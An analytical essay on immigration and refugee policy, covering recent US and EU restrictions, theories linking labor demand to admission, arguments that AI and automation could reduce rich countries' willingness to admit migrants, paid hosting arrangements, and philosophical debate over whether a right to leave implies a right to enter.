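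### Cuts to other immigration

The United States had a net gain of more than three million migrants in 2023 and more than two million in 2024, according to Brookings' *Assessing US immigration policy in the second Trump administration*. *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026* (Edelberg, Veuger and Watson, 2026) estimates a net loss of between 10,000 and 295,000 in 2025. Their December update, AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), projects a further net loss of 340,000 to 890,000 in 2026, and the US population would shrink at the middle of that range.

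Much of the change came from closing legal routes. *Legal Immigration Entry Cuts Hit 2.2 Million* (Xu 2026), a post written with David Bier for the pro-immigration Cato Institute, puts the reduction in legal entries since January 2025 at 2.2 million, including a million workers. Legal entries fell 2.7 times as much as illegal ones.

The European Union's new asylum rules took effect in June 2026. Officials now screen people who arrive without permission and decide some claims near the border within about twelve weeks, mainly claims from nationalities that rarely win asylum. EU countries must help the states where most people land, either by taking in some of the applicants or by paying, at a reference rate of €20,000 for each person they decline to take. In March 2025 the European Commission also proposed letting governments send rejected applicants to "return hubs", centers in non-EU countries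 where the applicants may never have been. Italy had already built two centers in Albania.

Some countries still accept large numbers of migrants. The EU has given temporary protection, with the right to work, to more than four million Ukrainians. Canada planned to admit 380,000 permanent residents in 2026, fewer than before but about one for every 110 inhabitants. In January 2026 Spain's government announced a plan to legalize about half a million migrants. Uganda lets refugees work and move freely and gives many of them a plot to farm. In late 2025, however, a Ugandan minister complained of falling aid and said the country would stop granting refugee status to new arrivals from Ethiopia, Eritrea and Somalia.

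### How far acceptance follows the need for workers

Margaret Peters, one of the political scientists who studied the Berlin emigration files, makes the best-developed argument that business needs decide immigration policy. In *Trading Barriers* (2017), she argues that the public in most countries has usually been wary of low-skilled immigrants, but governments admit them anyway when employers press hard enough. Peters thinks three changes have weakened that pressure. Imports drove many labor-intensive firms, such as clothing makers, out of business. Others moved their factories abroad. Those that stayed bought machines and needed fewer workers. As fewer firms pressed for immigration, politicians had less reason to resist voters who wanted restrictions.

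To test this, Peters scored the policies of 19 countries toward low-skilled immigrants from the late eighteenth century to the early twenty-first. Countries tended to restrict immigration when they opened to trade and when firms could move abroad more easily. In the United States, industries that faced more foreign competition or had become more productive lobbied less for immigration.

Farms are a useful test of Peters's account, because farmers cannot move their fields abroad and machines still pick soft fruit poorly. If the account is right, farm employers should have kept pressing for foreign workers, and they have. American officials certified about 48,000 jobs for seasonal foreign farm workers in 2005 and about 385,000 in 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration paused immigration raids on farms, hotels and restaurants after employers complained, but it lifted the pause within days.

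Restricting migration can also lead employers to adopt machines. In 1964 the United States ended the *bracero* program, which had brought in nearly half a million seasonal workers a year from Mexico at its height. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found that American farm wages rose no faster where growers lost the most workers. Growers bought machines or changed crops instead. Some of the restriction that Peters attributes to technology may therefore have led to its adoption.

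Studies of public opinion suggest that other motives matter more. David Card, Christian Dustmann and Ian Preston found in a survey of 21 European countries that worries about the makeup of neighborhoods, schools and workplaces explained two to five times as much of the variation in attitudes to immigration as worries about wages and taxes. Marco Tabellini found that immigration to American cities between 1910 and 1930 raised the employment of US-born people, but those cities still elected more politicians who wanted to restrict it. The reaction was stronger when the newcomers were culturally more distant. Taxes also matter. Gordon Hanson, Kenneth Scheve and Matthew Slaughter found that well-paid Americans, who pay more in tax, were more opposed to immigration in states where immigrants relied more on public services.

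These findings are mostly compatible with Peters's, because she explains why governments override public opposition, not where that opposition comes from. But together they imply a gloomier prediction than either does alone. If employers stopped asking for workers, the cultural objections would remain and nobody with money would argue against them.

Voters also care whether a newcomer can work. In 2016 Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner asked 18,000 people in 15 European countries to choose between fictional asylum seekers with randomly assigned characteristics. Respondents preferred people with better job prospects, but they also preferred people who had suffered torture, and Christians over Muslims. So an asylum seeker with no prospect of work would lose some public sympathy but not all of it.

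Thailand recently showed how quickly a need for workers can lead a country to let refugees work. Its government had kept refugees from Myanmar in border camps for decades, without the right to work. In August 2025 it agreed to let about 80,000 of them take legal jobs. Foreign aid to the camps had collapsed, and hundreds of thousands of Cambodian workers had gone home after fighting on the Thai-Cambodian border. UNHCR credits resettlement with helping to persuade the government, but employers also suddenly needed to replace the Cambodian workers, and the refugees were already in the country.

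The need for workers explains labor migration well, but it only partly explains how refugees are treated after they arrive, and it explains refugee admission poorly. Chad, one of the poorest countries in the world, hosts 1.5 million refugees because neighboring Sudan is at war. Labor demand also doesn't explain why the United States gives nearly all its refugee places to Afrikaners. In the Gulf monarchies, foreigners make up most of the workforce and their residence usually depends on a job, so machines that replaced them would remove the main reason to let them stay.

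### AI as a reason to close the door

On 14 September 2026 Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist at the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, wrote that progress in AI and robotics would weaken the incentives for mass migration. He urged the American right to "Accelerate robots, decelerate migration." *Here's How AI Could Help End Mass Migration* (Bolt, 2026) sympathetically explains his reasoning that migrants come for low-skilled jobs, which robots would take. Rufo added that Trump could immediately shut people without papers out of the banking system but had not, because farming, hotels, construction and personal care have powerful lobbies. He thought those lobbies would lose their reason to resist if robots could match workers who earn $15 to $20 an hour.

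Rufo's proposal closely follows Peters's theory. He wants to remove the business support that she thinks has kept borders open. He may overestimate how much that would reduce people's wish to come, since a person fleeing prison or hunger would want to leave whether or not a job was waiting.

Others in business and government have made related arguments. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, said in 2024 that rich countries with shrinking populations might do better than others, because replacing people with machines would cause them fewer social problems. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, Alex Karp of the software company Palantir said AI made it hard to see why a country would want large-scale immigration, except by people with specialized skills. JD Vance, the US vice president, told technology investors in 2025 that cheap labor was "a crutch that inhibits innovation".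 That summer, when farmers asked who would replace deported workers, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said automation was part of the answer.

The usual reply is that aging countries need workers soon, whatever machines may do later. The economist Lant Pritchett argued in *People Over Robots* (2023) that rich countries use talent and money to invent machines, such as driverless trucks, to replace workers who are scarce only because borders keep willing ones out. Governments often act as if they need those workers. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, came to power promising to stop migrant boats, but her government has approved about 500,000 work visas for 2026 to 2028. Japan, long reluctant to admit foreign workers, raised its five-year limit for one class of them to 820,000 in 2024.

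Aging also pushes countries to automate. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries whose workforces aged faster adopted more industrial robots. The argument that aging countries need migrants seems sound for the next several years, because old people need care and Italy evidently prefers hiring foreign carers to going without. But if machines could support and care for a retired population, a shrinking workforce would no longer be a reason to admit migrants.

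### When many countries stop needing workers at once

In almost every earlier mass emigration, the places people left and the places they went were in different situations. Highland landlords had too many tenants while Australia had too few workers, and Spain had surplus workers while German factories were hiring. The main difficulty for the hopeful reply is that AI, though it would probably spread unevenly, could make labor useless in many countries within a few years. People would then have more reason to leave just as other countries had more reason to refuse them entry.

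A country whose income came from AI might have a further reason to refuse migrants. Suppose ten million citizens share an AI income of $1 trillion a year equally, or $100,000 each. An immigrant to an economy of workers adds her own output, but here she would add none, and she would take a share if she joined on equal terms. A million newcomers would cut each person's payment to about $90,900. If the newcomers got a fixed $15,000 instead, each citizen would lose $1,500. Voters who had little objection to immigrants who worked might object strongly to sharing a dividend with them, and the compromise that cost citizens least would be to let people in without full membership.

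Refugee law would protect few of those leaving. The 1951 Refugee Convention covers people who fear persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A government that stopped running schools and hospitals for people it no longer needed would not be persecuting them under the Convention unless it singled them out on one of those grounds. Otherwise, other countries could legally treat those who left as ordinary migrants.

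### A million people looking for a place

Suppose that 1 percent of a country of 100 million people leaves in one year. That rate is high but not extraordinary, since Ireland lost about 1.5 percent a year in the late 1950s. The table shows how long it would take to place those million people at various rates of intake, if every place went to them.

| Rate | People a year | Time to place one million |
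|---|---|---|
| Resettlement places offered for 2026 | 20,216 | 49 years |
| Arrivals by resettlement and sponsorship, 2025 | 81,800 | 12 years |
| Resettlement places offered for 2024 | 195,064 | 5 years |
| Transfers from Southeast Asia at the pace of September 1979 | 306,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| All permanent immigration to the mostly rich countries of the OECD, 2024 | about 6.2 million | 2 months |

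Another million would leave the following year, and 2.37 million refugees are already waiting. Only the category in the last row could absorb that many people. It consists largely of workers, relatives and people moving freely within the EU, and governments can shrink it, as the United States has just done.

The table leaves out the most common way people escape, which is crossing the nearest border. Some four million Ukrainians found refuge in the EU within a year of Russia's invasion in 2022, and Venezuela's neighbors took in millions before they tightened their rules. Neighboring countries can therefore take in a million people a year when they are willing, and it helps if they still need workers themselves.

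### Cheap support and one willing host

Defenders of the hopeful reply can argue that abundance would make this affordable. Supporting a million newcomers at $20,000 each would cost $20 billion a year, about 0.4 percent of Germany's national income. If machines made Germany ten times richer and the cost of supporting a person stayed the same, the share would fall to 0.04 percent. Rich countries would not even have to give a larger share of their income than they do now. For decades they have given roughly a third of one percent in foreign aid, far below the 0.7 percent they promised in 1970. If their incomes grew tenfold, that same share would pay for ten times as much.

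This argument is good for food, shelter and medicine but weaker for admission, because voters' concerns about immigration are only partly about money. A tenfold rise in income would not change who their neighbors are, and that concern mattered more than wages and taxes in the survey that Card and his colleagues studied. Higher incomes would not create land in popular cities either, though they would make building cheaper. Rich countries may find it easiest to pay for refugees who stay elsewhere.

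A second reply is that people who want to leave need only one rich country to admit them. Suppose each of thirty rich countries has a one in ten chance of doing so. If their choices were independent, the chance that at least one would admit them would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent.

The choices are unlikely to be independent. The same technology would reach all thirty countries, and their voters would read the same news. Each country's decision also depends on the others', because the last one to stay open would receive the people the others turned away. Sweden faced this problem in 2015, when about 163,000 people applied for asylum there, equal to 1.6 percent of its population. That November its government introduced border checks and cut asylum rights to the EU's minimum. A much richer host might stay open longer. It might also build new towns for newcomers, or welcome them because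 its own population was shrinking. But if 1 percent of the people in countries totaling two billion left each year, a lone host would receive 20 million of them annually.

### Paying other countries to host

Rich countries that don't want refugees can pay others to take them, and several already do. In 2016 the EU promised Türkiye €6 billion to support Syrian refugees there, and Türkiye agreed to take back people who crossed to the Greek islands. Britain agreed in 2022 to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The British Supreme Court found Rwanda unsafe for them, and the next government dropped the scheme after Britain had spent about £700 million and sent only four people, all volunteers.

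The amount governments pay other countries to accept deportees varies widely. In 2025 the United States agreed to pay Eswatini, a small kingdom in southern Africa, $5.1 million to take up to 160 deportees, or about $32,000 each. The same year, Australia agreed to pay the Pacific island of Nauru A$408 million upfront, plus yearly payments, to take about 350 people it could not deport to their own countries or legally keep detaining. The upfront payment alone is more than A$1.1 million per person. Governments pay such sums to resolve an awkward legal problem involving a few people. For the roughly one million Rohingya in Bangladesh, donors have been arguing over about $450 per person a year.

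The best argument for paid hosting is that everyone could gain. The refugees would live in safety, a poor country would earn a steady income, and a country made rich by AI would barely notice the expense. The hosts would have a reason to want newcomers even if the newcomers could produce nothing. The 1979 agreement on the Vietnamese boat people also depended on rich countries paying, though those countries had to take in refugees as well.

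Paid hosts would still want the money, but they would treat people well only as far as the payments required. Nauru's phosphate, its main source of wealth, had largely run out before Australia began sending asylum seekers there in 2001. In some recent years, Australian money has supplied roughly half of the government's revenue. A host in that position can't easily complain if the terms get worse. Refugees then depend on a government that depends on another government, and neither needs them. The payer can also lose interest, as Uganda and Bangladesh are finding. At a UN meeting in August 2026, some states asked how large hosts like these would cope with UNHCR's cuts.

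A host country has some bargaining power if it can let migrants move on to richer countries. In early 2020 Türkiye, which wanted more European support, stopped preventing migrants from reaching the Greek border, and thousands went. If automated surveillance made rich countries' borders nearly impossible to cross, hosts would lose most of this power, and the payments they receive might shrink.

Money paid into a fund in advance would be safer than a yearly grant, because the donor country's later leaders could not cut it off. To pay out $1,000 a year forever, a fund earning 4 percent after inflation would need $25,000. At $450 per person a year, an endowment for the 1.14 million Rohingya registered in the Bangladeshi camps would cost about $13 billion, less than four times UNHCR's 2025 income. Independent trustees could release the money only while the host treated people decently. No government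 has tried this on such a scale, but an AI-rich country could easily afford it. The arrangement would be worst if the donor were the government the people had fled, because they would still depend on it.

### Family and moral ties

Countries also admit people for reasons unrelated to work. Relatives of citizens and residents receive around 60 percent of American permanent residence permits in a typical year, and citizens would still want to bring in their spouses if machines did most of the work. But a sponsor in the United States must normally show an income above 125 percent of the official poverty line. If most sponsors had no wages, a rule like this could keep families apart unless it counted dividends or public payments, much as the need for a rich sponsor kept many German Jews from immigrating.

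Governments have recently admitted very large numbers of people out of moral commitment. European countries took in Ukrainians in 2022 with hardly any debate about their skills, and households housed many of them. Sympathy for a neighbor attacked by a common enemy probably explains most of this, so the response doesn't show how the same governments would treat people from a distant country whose rulers had stopped providing for them. Obligations to wartime allies are also less dependable than they looked after the Vietnam War. By October 2026 the United States had suspended entry even for Afghans who had been promised visas for helping its forces. The Trump administration's preference for Afrikaners shows that a government can favor people it feels an affinity with when it doesn't need workers, and that such affinity excludes most people.

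### Whether a right to leave implies a right to enter

Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense for international law to recognize a right to leave without a right to enter. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, argues that it does not. He gives the familiar reasons that people need to escape from states that violate their basic rights and have an interest in choosing where to live. He adds that even a decent government has power over its citizens that they do not have over it, and that being able to leave makes this inequality less objectionable, much as a right to divorce makes an unequal marriage less oppressive.

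A right to leave protects people only if they have somewhere to go. Sharp concludes that states must together ensure that everyone can enter at least one decent country. An offer of entry to North Korea would not count. He would prefer a system that gave people several options and let families move together, but he does not think equality strictly requires open borders.

Sharp argues that foreign states should bear the burden because they are already involved. They build walls and send people back, which helps keep rulers in control of their subjects. He compares this with the laws of slavery in the United States, under which slave catchers did not own the people they returned but made the owners' power inescapable. Sharp also thinks that a real chance to leave gives people more bargaining power at home. That point fails for people whose rulers would be glad to see them go, but his argument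 about escape still applies to them because it does not depend on what the rulers want.

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, goes further in *Free to Move* (2020). He calls moving to a better-governed place "foot voting" and thinks it gives people more political freedom than the ballot box, because one vote almost never decides an election while a decision to move changes the mover's life. He answers most objections to immigration by proposing remedies narrower than exclusion, such as taxing newcomers more or limiting their access to welfare if they cost too much. Applied to the country with the AI dividend, this would mean admitting people without giving them a share, and Somin could fairly say that many would prefer that to staying where they were. But migrants without benefits can support themselves only if their labor has value. With neither wages nor a dividend, they would need charity,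 and the country might soon have an impoverished class of residents with no vote.

Christopher Heath Wellman defends a state's right to exclude by appealing to freedom of association. A person may leave a marriage, but that doesn't give them a right to marry someone who is unwilling. In the same way, Wellman thinks, citizens may leave their state and other states may turn them away. He accepts that rich countries owe a great deal to people in danger, but thinks they can meet that duty by sending help abroad instead of admitting anyone. Paid hosting would satisfy him if it really protected people.

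In a book-length debate with Wellman, Phillip Cole points out a weakness in the comparison with marriage. People can live without a spouse, but they cannot live outside all states, so anyone who leaves one state needs another to admit them. This hardly matters while many countries need workers, because one of them will usually say yes. If they all stopped needing workers, each could refuse for reasons Wellman would accept, and the right to leave would be useless to the people who most needed it.

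David Miller, another defender of border controls, thinks people are entitled to an adequate range of options in life, not to every option. He expects states to admit their fair share of refugees, but he does not think a state that has done so must also take refugees whom other states unfairly refuse. On his view, a country could turn away a refugee without doing anything wrong. Sharp thinks that while states fail to set up a fair system, each must admit substantially more people than it does now, though not unlimited numbers. The few countries that took this duty seriously would carry most of the burden, as Sweden briefly did.
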